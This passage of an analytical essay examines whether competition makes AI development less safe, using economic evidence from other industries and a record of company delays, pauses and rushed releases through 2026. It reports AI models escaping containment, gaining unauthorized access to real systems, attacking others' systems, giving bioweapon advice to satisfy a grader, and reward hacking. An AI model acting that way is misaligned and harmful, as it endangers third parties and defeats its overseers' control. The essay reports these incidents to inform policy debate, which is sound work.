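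Joint standards are the easiest agreements to defend legally. Companies can agree on how to test for dangerous abilities, protect models from theft and report accidents, and courts will usually judge these agreements by the rule of reason. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. This leeway helps with much of what the White House Accord contains, though even its regular meetings carry some risk if companies discuss prices or release dates. It doesn't help with agreements on pace, and the forms of cooperation that are easiest to defend in court tend to slow companies the least.

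### The cartel objection

Some critics think the companies want an exemption from competition law for its own sake. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose ways to structure safety talks without an exemption. Trent writes that the word "frontier" sounds statesmanlike but acts as a barrier to competitors.

The suspicion predates the pacing debate, and people who agree on little else share it. Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI startups, wrote in *Politics and the Future* (2023) that big technology companies are more interested in capturing regulators and preserving their monopolies than in progress. The writer Cory Doctorow, a critic of big technology companies, argued in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that rules requiring large platforms to police their users also protect those platforms,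 because small rivals can't afford to comply. The protected companies earn extra income because others can't enter their market, and economists call this income a rent.

If evaluators, tests and reports cost $200 million a year, they would take 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 40% of the revenue of a startup that takes in $500 million. A law can exempt small companies from its strictest duties, as California's SB 53 does. But this protects startups only until they try to compete at the frontier, where established companies would most like to avoid new rivals.

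A limit on the pace of development can protect the leading companies, depending on its form. Requiring every company to cut its research by half would keep them in the same order and make the leader's advantage last longer, while a fixed cap on capability would stop the leader first and let the others catch up. A company that wanted to protect its lead would therefore prefer the uniform cut. OpenAI's proposed thresholds are closer to a cap, which is slight evidence that it isn't trying to protect its lead, although a company that expected to pass the safety test before its rivals could still gain from the thresholds.

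Pacing also differs from an ordinary cartel in its effect on output. Oil producers that collude sell less oil at a higher price, whereas an AI developer that moves chips from research to customers can sell more of its present model, and might have to cut the price to do so. Gan therefore suggests treating rules on research differently from agreements on prices or output, but adds that his model doesn't include prices and can't show that customers would gain. Customers would still get worse models than they would have without pacing, and they would lose the benefits that made Amodei enthusiastic about AI, such as earlier cures for diseases.

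A company sincerely concerned about safety and one hoping to form a cartel would both ask for a joint slowdown, so the terms they accept are better evidence of their motives. An exemption that expires after two years, excludes any discussion of prices, and lets an outsider set the limit would take little from a company that cares only about safety, but would remove most of the benefit for one that wants to profit from reduced competition. Amodei's request for a *narrow* waiver and his support for continued liability fit the sincere motive better than a request for a broad exemption would. None of the companies has yet had to accept or refuse specific terms.

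### Rivals outside the agreement

An American mandate would bind every developer in the United States, including companies that don't exist yet, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. Suppose the companies inside an agreement lead a Chinese rival by eight months and drop to half speed while the rival continues at full speed. The rival catches up after 16 months. In that time the leaders make eight months of progress, so they gain eight months for safety work. If they drop to a quarter of full speed instead, the rival catches up in less than 11 months, and they again gain eight. However much they slow down, the time they can gain before losing first place equals the lead they started with.

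With a lead of that size, the leaders cannot gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for unless the rival also slows down. If a shortage of chips held the rival to three quarters of full speed, the leaders could go at half speed for 32 months and gain 16 months. This is presumably why Amodei combines pacing with limits on chip exports and supports three bills that would tighten them. The rival might also slow down without export controls, to the extent that it advances by copying the leaders.

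Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He argues that a slightly better model doesn't obviously lead to military domination, because factories, energy and alliances also matter. And if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. His objection is stronger against racing for a small lead than against keeping a large one, since a large lead also makes it possible to slow down.

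An agreement that included China would remove the problem but create a harder one, which is verifying that both sides comply. An evaluator working inside Anthropic can count its chips, but neither government is likely to give the other's inspectors that kind of access. So far the two countries have a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. They can use it to warn each other after an accident, but it doesn't limit what either side builds. Export controls might give China a reason to negotiate, or they might convince it that the United States wants to use a slowdown to stay ahead.

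Outside rivals would also limit how much a cartel disguised as a safety agreement could overcharge. If American developers agreed to slow down and then raised their prices, many of their customers could switch to a Chinese open-weight model and run it themselves. This limit becomes tighter as the Chinese models catch up. The same customers would leave if American models merely stopped improving, so this competition would also weaken a genuine safety agreement.

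## What other industries show about competition and safety

Critics who call a joint slowdown a cartel assume that competition serves the public, while the companies that want a slowdown assume that competition makes AI more dangerous. There are too few frontier developers, with too short a history, to test either assumption directly. Economists have tested similar assumptions in other fields, where they could measure both how hard people compete and how good or safe the results are.

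### Racing to publish protein structures

To find the shape of a protein, a laboratory grows crystals of it, fires X-rays at them and fits a three-dimensional model to the data. Scientists then deposit the structure in a public database, which scores how sharp the data are and how well the model fits them. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores to study 20,434 proteins whose structures nobody had deposited before.

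They estimated how promising each project had looked in advance by predicting its citations from facts such as the protein's source organism and the number of earlier papers that discussed it. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of this ranking with projects at the 10th. Two or more teams raced for the same structure in about 10% of the promising cases and 6% of the less promising ones. Scientists finished the promising projects about two and a half months sooner, or 11% faster, but the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move an average structure into about the bottom quarter.

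Differences in size and complexity, which could make promising proteins harder to work on, accounted for only a tenth of the quality gap. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to map many kinds of protein, and who publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. In these groups, the quality of promising projects suffered less. In a survey experiment across several sciences, researchers who believed a project was very competitive planned to work faster and run fewer checks.

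The main weakness of Hill and Stein's study is that a project's promise is only a rough guide to how much competition it faces, and the database doesn't record rivals who gave up early. When they compared projects led by the same scientist, the quality gap remained, but the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant. Their evidence that competition lowers quality is therefore stronger than their evidence that it does so by making scientists rush.

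The damage was mostly temporary, because other teams later produced better versions of most of the poor structures. Hill and Stein estimate that this rework has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. The penalty for coming second was also modest. A companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), found that teams that lost a race received 21% fewer citations than the winners. If scientists cut corners to avoid a penalty of that size, AI companies that expect the winner to take most of the market have a much stronger reason to do so.

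### Garages that compete for drivers

In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the price of the test, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. Those drivers then return for repairs, and other people breathe the exhaust.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analyzed 28 million car tests done at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points. That is a small effect, even relative to the 7% of cars that fail. With one more rival nearby, garages pass about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

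Several checks suggest that the cause is cheating to keep customers. Garages that test only their own fleets, such as those of police departments and utilities, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. The effect also disappeared for cars from 2001 onward, whose tests are harder to manipulate. New garages, many of which close within a year, responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. But Bennett and colleagues inferred the cheating from pass rates rather than observing it, and garages choose where to open, so other differences between neighborhoods could explain part of the effect.

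Barahona, Montero and Skorin (*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, 2026) think the effect in New York is small because garages there already had plenty of competition. They studied Chile, where the government decides how many firms may test cars in each area, and about half of the areas have only one. In more than 15 million tests of older cars, existing firms' pass rates rose by nearly 10 percentage points after a new firm arrived. Emissions pass rates rose from 90% to about 95%, so the firms were rejecting about half as many polluting cars. The effect was largest where a monopoly ended, and further rivals added little. This resembles Polborn's theoretical result that two competitors are enough to create a danger.

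Air pollution rose by about 20% in areas where a new firm arrived. The government mostly added firms where the number of vehicles was growing, which could explain some of the extra pollution, but not why the same car passed more easily than before. Traffic accidents did not measurably increase, even though firms also became more lenient about brakes and other safety equipment. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers who learn of a dangerous fault repair it anyway or drive more carefully. Drivers have less reason to act on pollution, because it harms strangers.

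These garages resemble AI auditors more than AI developers. A developer that hires its own auditor, as under the White House Accord, is like a driver choosing a garage, and an auditor who fails too many models may lose clients. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area to a single firm, or assigning drivers to a station and making it costly to switch. The equivalent for AI would be evaluators that developers can't choose.

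Competition may also lead manufacturers to cheat. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that compared carmakers' emissions with their market shares and the number of similar models on sale. The research found more cheating where competition was fiercer. Volkswagen's cars could detect likely laboratory tests and change how they ran, so ordinary testing did not reveal the pollution.

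### Airlines short of money

Airline passengers want safe flights, but an airline that is losing money may still spend less on maintenance and training. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this with data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She used each airline's operating margin, its profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue, to predict its accidents in the following year.

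Airlines' profit margins typically differed by 7.6 percentage points, and a margin higher by that amount was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million flights. The relationship was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so it doesn't just reflect good managers being good at both profit and safety. It was clearest for the smaller airlines in her sample, and she found no clear effect for the largest.

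Because accidents are rare, these estimates are imprecise, and the main one narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Rose also studied incidents, which are hazardous events short of an accident and were almost 30 times as common. For small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer incidents. But the largest airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. This may be because airlines report many incidents themselves, and a careful airline may report more.

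A later study of 133 airlines from 1990 to 2007 found, by contrast, that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. One explanation is that a manager who is just short of a target can reach it by cutting a little from safety, while one who is far from it can't. If so, a listed AI company might be riskiest in a quarter when it could just meet investors' expectations, rather than in one with heavy losses.

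### Why deregulation did not make flying more dangerous

In 1978 Congress began to let American airlines set their own fares and routes, which the Civil Aeronautics Board had controlled until then. Many people expected safety to suffer. In *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, McKenzie quotes the attorney Paul Stephen Dempsey, who wrote in 1990 that price competition had had "a deleterious effect upon carrier safety".

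Rose found no rise in accident risk after deregulation. Accident rates fell by about 7% a year over the period she studied, as aircraft and air traffic control improved. This is compatible with her finding about profits. If deregulation had cut an airline's profit margin by 7.6 points, her estimate implies about 8% more accidents, which roughly one year of technical progress would offset. Deregulation could therefore have slowed the improvement slightly without a visible effect in the figures.

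The effect was at most small for several reasons. Congress deregulated fares and routes but not safety, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to set and enforce minimum standards, so no airline could lawfully undercut its rivals by skipping required maintenance. Crashes are also public, and people know which airline was flying the plane. That airline loses the plane and many future passengers, pays the victims' families, and faces higher insurance premiums.

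Nobody has separated these influences, but Rose suggests that profits may matter less to the safety of the largest airlines because the FAA watches them more closely. Another possible explanation is that they can borrow more easily in a bad year.

### Banks with less to lose

A bank's charter, its license to operate, is valuable when there are few competitors, because the bank can earn high profits for years. The owners lose those profits if the bank fails. Suppose a bank has 5 of its owners' money in it and a charter worth 10. A risky loan has an equal chance of earning 8 or ruining the bank. The owners refuse to make it, because they could lose 15 to gain 8. If competition reduces the charter's value to 2, they could lose only 7, so they make the loan. Depositors don't object, because the government insures their deposits.

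Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this argument to explain why American banks got into trouble in the 1980s, after decades in which deposit insurance had worked well. He studied 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986 and measured the value of their charters by comparing the market value of their assets with the value in their accounts. As competition reduced charter values, banks held less capital and took more risk. But a bank's market value can also fall for other reasons, such as bad loans, that make it more likely to fail, which weakens the study's evidence.

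Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, found that valuable charters restrained banks' risk-taking less in later years, even though the charters had become more valuable. They link this to stricter capital rules and supervision from the early 1990s, which limited risk whether or not a bank had a valuable charter.

A nineteenth-century rule provides better evidence of cause and effect. Founding a national bank in an American town of more than 6,000 people required twice as much capital as in a smaller town. Towns just above and just below the limit were otherwise similar, but new banks could enter the smaller ones more easily. In *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022) found that banks in the smaller towns lent more, which helped the local economy, but also took more risks and were more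 likely to default. There was no federal deposit insurance at the time, so competition can make banks riskier even without it.

Other researchers disagree about how general this is. Havránek and Žigraiová, in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little connection between competition and stability in either direction. The results depended on how researchers defined the two. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, show that concentration can make banks riskier. For example, a bank with few rivals charges more for loans, and borrowers who owe more interest are more likely to default. Corbae and Levine (2024), in *Competition, Stability, and Efficiency in the Banking Industry*, find that competition makes banks more fragile, but that better governance and tighter limits on how much banks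 can borrow can prevent this.

By Keeley's reasoning, AI companies worth more than a trillion dollars should be careful because they have so much to lose. But much of an AI developer's value comes from expected growth, which it can also lose by failing to advance, whereas a bank can protect a valuable charter without expanding.

### Competition and the speed of innovation

These studies of safety don't show whether more competition would make AI advance faster. The best-known evidence on that question is *Competition and Innovation* (2005), by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. They used profit margins to measure competition and patents to measure innovation in 17 British industries from 1973 to 1994, giving more weight to often-cited patents. Innovation was highest at a moderate level of competition and lower at both extremes, a pattern known as an inverted U.

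Their explanation depends on how close the rivals are. Suppose a leading firm earns 5 a year and a trailing firm earns nothing. Two equal firms each earn 2 if competition is mild and 0.5 if it is fierce.

| | Gain from pulling ahead of an equal | Gain from catching up with a leader |
|---|---|---|
| Mild competition | 3 | 2 |
| Fierce competition | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Fierce competition makes evenly matched firms innovate more to get ahead of each other, but it gives a firm that is behind little reason to catch up. It also means that firms don't stay level for long, so more industries end up with a leader and a follower. As these industries become more common, further competition eventually reduces innovation. As the theory predicts, the positive effect of competition on innovation was stronger in industries where firms had similar technology.

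Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, and the economist Aamir Hashmi later found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation in American data instead of an inverted U. But if Aghion and colleagues are right, fiercer competition should speed up AI development while the leading developers are close together, and discourage those far behind unless they can catch up cheaply by copying.

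### Where AI fits

The cases differ in how easily people can notice a failure and hold someone responsible for it.

| | Are failures frequent? | Are they visible? | Can people trace them to one firm or team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Yes | Yes, to specialists | Yes |
| Emissions tests | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Airlines | Rare per flight, but regular across the industry | Yes | Yes |
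| Banks | In waves | Often only years after the bad loans | Yes, but insurers or taxpayers may pay |
| Everyday AI faults | Yes | Yes, to customers | Usually |
| AI catastrophes | None so far | Perhaps too late | Uncertain |

Customers can punish a developer for everyday faults such as deleted files, but a catastrophe would be harder to trace to one developer, especially if a criminal had modified an open-weight model or if agents from several companies took part. Some serious incidents can still be traced. For example, people know that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack involving Hugging Face.

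The protein studies show that scientists hurry even when their quality scores are public and their names are on the work, because most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes first. AI developers also compete to be first, which airlines mostly don't. AI companies have more reason to be careful than the garages, which lose almost nothing from dirty air, because a large enough disaster would hurt the companies too.

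The AI industry also has nothing like the FAA, and would have trouble copying the way regulators learn from accidents. Rose's main results are based on 726 airline-years and nearly a thousand accidents, which were barely enough to detect the effect of profits. Five frontier AI developers would take about 145 years to provide as many company-years, and even one catastrophe in that time could be unacceptable.

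Regulators could learn faster by studying near misses, as Rose did with airline incidents. AI companies have begun to promise that they will report serious incidents. But Rose's results for the largest airlines are a reason not to rank companies by how many incidents they report, since the company that reports the most may be the one that looks hardest for them. Punishing companies for every incident they report might also discourage reporting without reducing the number of incidents.

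## What AI companies have done

Evidence from airlines and garages can only suggest how AI developers will behave. The developers' own record is short, but it includes several models that companies held back and several that they rushed to release.

A delay is good evidence of restraint if the company gave something up by waiting, cited safety as its reason, and nothing simpler explains the delay, such as a chip shortage or a training run that went badly. Anthropic's decision in June 2026 to cut off all customers from two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, fails this test because it wasn't voluntary. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic shuts down Fable 5, Mythos 5*, the US government had ordered the company to end foreign nationals' access, and Anthropic shut the models off for everyone to be sure of complying. Anthropic objected that the trick the government had found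 for getting around Fable's safeguards exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

Haste is also hard to prove, because a safeguard can fail even at a company that is in no hurry. The best evidence is a test or safety document that a company cut short or postponed to meet a launch date.

### Two early delays

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that the company did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it began offering Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, in November 2022, and had become the company most people associate with chatbots. Anthropic may have given up that position by waiting, which would make this one of the most expensive delays on record.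 But the company was young and might not have had enough compute to serve millions of users anyway. The delay also had no visible effect on Anthropic's rivals, most of which had no way of knowing about it.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023. It spent the intervening seven months testing and adjusting the model, with help from more than 50 outside experts. Some of the adjustments made the model more useful as well as safer. The delay was only partial, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT on an older model in the meantime and Microsoft was already using GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in February.

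OpenAI also asked forecasters how the launch of GPT-4 might speed up the industry. According to the document OpenAI published with the model, they predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the model less would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI launched GPT-4 without the six-month delay, after Google had announced its own chatbot in February in response to ChatGPT. Anthropic opened Claude to customers the same day GPT-4 came out.

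### A week for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In mid-February 2025, days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of Anthropic's safety team told Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the company was then closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. The testers offered to work through the night and finish testing in 72 hours. Amodei told them they would do a bad job that way and should take longer. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

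Amodei called the delay "painful", but the direct loss was small. Anthropic's sales were running at $1 billion to $2 billion a year, or $20 million to $40 million a week, and most customers presumably kept paying for the older model. The investment round was the larger worry. Rivals were also releasing models during this period, with Musk's company releasing Grok 3 just before the new Claude and OpenAI releasing GPT-4.5 three days after it.

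The episode is stronger evidence that Anthropic was willing to delay than its length suggests, because nobody knew at the start how the tests would turn out. If the tests had confirmed the danger, Anthropic's policy would have required stronger safeguards or a weaker model. But the account comes mainly from Amodei, and a week's delay is weak evidence of what the company would have done if it had needed to wait six months.

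### The training pauses of 2026

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its newest models, citing the attack on Hugging Face and the early signs of danger from Astra. OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had meant "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no figure. It also disclosed that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models could use tools. Axios reported that OpenAI's written safety policy required it to slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place, so the company's own commitment had some effect.

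The pause came at a bad time for OpenAI. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reported that OpenAI's investors were unhappy with its growth. Its revenue rose 18% from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion.

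The same article mentions that online commenters suspected safety could become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell such an excuse from a real safety pause. OpenAI tied its pause to a real attack and described the security work in detail, which makes an excuse less likely. But Altman said that a new model would still arrive soon and that the pause would affect later releases. The main effect would therefore be on models that nobody outside the company had seen, which makes it almost impossible to measure.

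Anthropic first responded by distinguishing itself from OpenAI, saying its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had itself paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning "for several weeks". It did so after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. So the pause had probably begun before Anthropic contrasted itself with OpenAI. Companies may therefore hold back more often than the public record suggests, and a rival's public statement is a poor guide to what it is doing.

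*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described the two companies as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. A commentator who many think works at OpenAI called the pauses a possible success for the employees' letter about pacing, but added, "Next time let's do it proactively". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

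A month later, OpenAI again paused training of its most powerful models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that on September 20 an internal research model had escaped through a gap in the filters around its training environment, and that OpenAI's kill switch had failed. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model as it announced that AI was greatly speeding up its own research.

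These pauses meet the conditions for restraint fairly well, because each company stopped valuable work and gave a specific reason. But a company that has just lost control of a model would probably have to fix its security even if it cared only about lawsuits and its reputation. So the pauses are strong evidence that accidents slow companies down, but weaker evidence that companies slow down to prevent accidents.

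### Models for selected users

Anthropic kept its Mythos models from most customers until June 2026 because it feared cyberattacks, a decision it made before any of those accidents. A shortage of compute might also explain the decision, because powerful models are expensive to run and Anthropic was so short of chips later that year that it paid high prices for them.

Anthropic's other choices that spring support the safety explanation. In April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused development of most new features. A company that only lacked chips would have had no reason to take engineers off products. But much of this work protected Anthropic itself, because it made the models harder to steal.

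By August, OpenAI was also releasing some models to selected partners first. The spread of this practice fits Amodei's "Race to the Top". Axios wrote of the two companies that "neither is stopping".

### Shortened tests and late documents

Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, its safety team had about a week to run the main tests for catastrophic risks. Employees told the Washington Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release, and one said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI denied that it had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

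In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week to examine its o3 model before release. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said automated tests had sped up the work, which is plausible for routine checks but less so for dangers that people find by trying unusual things over many weeks.

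Some companies have released models before publishing the documents that describe their safety tests. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental, though anyone could use the model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its document in August. Late documents don't prove that the tests were late, but nobody outside the companies could check the tests while people were using the models.

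The clearest example of haste from 2026 comes from Anthropic's own account of how it trained its models. In reinforcement learning, a model practices on sets of automatically scored tasks called "environments", and it can learn to cheat if the scoring is flawed. By the spring, Anthropic was producing environments "faster than our systems could vet them". It also found that in some runs it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its thinking.

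In February, the company had already discarded three days of training on Mythos after the model began trying to please imaginary reviewers. In April, it froze all changes to the environments for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from cheating to broken tasks, and returned them to use only after fixing them. Human reviewers still sometimes dismissed warnings after that which turned out to be correct.

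Anthropic then tested what such flaws can do by training a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy an automatic grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. Anthropic suspects that the flaws it had missed contributed to the summer's incidents, though it doesn't think they were the only cause. The experiment used many bad environments at once, so it can't show how much harm a few would do. But it is direct evidence that hurrying one step of training can make a model more dangerous in situations largely unrelated to that step.

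In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reported another lapse at Anthropic, whose exchanges with contractors lacked the filters for 11 months. The failure was serious, but Anthropic disclosed it in its own risk report, and nobody has shown that the company left the filters off to save time.

### Scores for keeping promises

Individual cases reach the news because somebody leaks them or a company wants credit. Researchers have tried to avoid this selection bias by scoring many companies against the same criteria.

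*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used public information to score 16 companies on eight promises made to the Biden administration from July 2023 on, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Companies may have good reasons not to describe their security in public, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean their security is poor.

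In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set in advance. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published, using 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from each of the others would score 52%. The promise to stop development mattered most for pace, but almost none of the frameworks specified a level of capability at which the company would pause.

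The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, including risk assessment, current harms and plans for controlling very powerful AI.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
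| Musk's xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Z.ai | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Alibaba | – | D− |

No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that people can't control. The institute chose the indicators and favors stricter limits on AI, which may have lowered the grades but wouldn't explain the differences between companies. Both editions predate the accidents and pauses of 2026.

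None of these scores measures how fast a company develops models, so it can raise its grade by publishing more about its tests while speeding up development.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

Anthropic, which has the best grade in the index, sped up. METR published its assessment of the company on November 5, 2026, after the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there. They examined data on training, compute and internal test scores and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

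The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores. After October 2025, it rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

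AP's (2026) report that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier is a little too simple. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where success is easy to judge, and progress on vaguer work could be slower. However, the evidence that Anthropic removed may be stronger than what METR could publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone could suggest steady progress apart from a single jump with Mythos. The faster trend is clear only with the inclusion of models that Anthropic had not released.

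If AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If each used to provide half of the progress and compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double (½ + 3 × ½ = 2). Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the researchers' work, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much work.

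Cotra estimates a range of four to nine and raises it to about ten because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's employees informally put their own speed-up at about twelve. People are bad at judging how much AI helps them, so the agreement between these figures means less than it seems to. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a similar survey, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

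In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its safety policy. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version, which METR could read. In that version, the company's best estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

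In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but a company that would face new duties at 2 has a reason to report a number below it. Readers of the public version couldn't see how close the number was to 2. They know about the gap only because Anthropic let an outsider compare the public and nonpublic versions, which a company with more to hide would probably not have done.

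Anthropic's April freeze and August pause came in the same year that its progress doubled. They may have slowed the company somewhat, but a company that moves at twice its old speed and stops completely for one month of the year still makes as much progress as it used to make in 22 months. Anthropic stopped only part of its training. Because much of the speed-up comes from AI, a company can now go faster without more effort or money, so it would have to cut back deliberately just to keep its former pace.

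### Do leaders hold back more than laggards?

In Armstrong's model, a company can be careful when it has a large lead, but not when the race is close. OpenAI's record fits this. It spent seven months testing GPT-4, when it was well ahead, but gave some testers of o3 less than a week, when Google and others had caught up. Because both models came from the same company, differences in character between companies can't explain the change. Other changes might, such as automated testing and smaller, more frequent releases, which may each need less testing.

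Sorting the main cases by whether the company had a clear lead at the time gives a rough picture:

| Case | Clear lead? |
|---|---|
| **Restraint** | |
| Anthropic withholds Claude, 2022 | Yes, over public models |
| OpenAI tests GPT-4, 2022–23 | Yes |
| Anthropic retests Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | No |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI's training pauses, 2026 | No |
| Anthropic's training pauses, August and November 2026 | No |
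| **Haste** | |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, 2024 | No |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | No |
| OpenAI's o3, 2025 | No |
| Musk's Grok 4, 2025 | No |
| **Either** | |
| Anthropic's training environments, spring 2026 | Yes |

Anthropic's conduct in the spring could be classed as restraint because of the month-long freeze, or as haste because of what made the freeze necessary. If it is classed as restraint, all four cases with a clear lead are cases of restraint, which would happen by chance about 11% of the time even if a lead made no difference. If it is classed as haste, the chance of a pattern at least as strong as the one in the table rises to 35%. This one disputable judgment therefore affects the result more than anything else in the table, and the judgments about who was ahead are just as disputable. The cases also aren't independent, since Anthropic and OpenAI account for every case of restraint.

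This pattern would also be likely even if leaders were no more careful than anyone else. The company in front is the first to build a model that can break into computer systems or help with a weapon, so it is the first with something to hold back. A company a year behind has no such model yet, and by the time it builds one, others may have already released similar models.

The AI Safety Index partly avoids that problem, because it also grades companies on policies they could adopt at any time. The three companies with the best grades are the three leading developers. They may be able to afford more safety staff, but Meta and Musk's company are also rich and got Ds, so wealth isn't the whole explanation. Being careful could also help a company lead if it attracts better researchers, as Amodei believes. The experiment with human players also found only weak evidence that falling behind makes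 people less careful.

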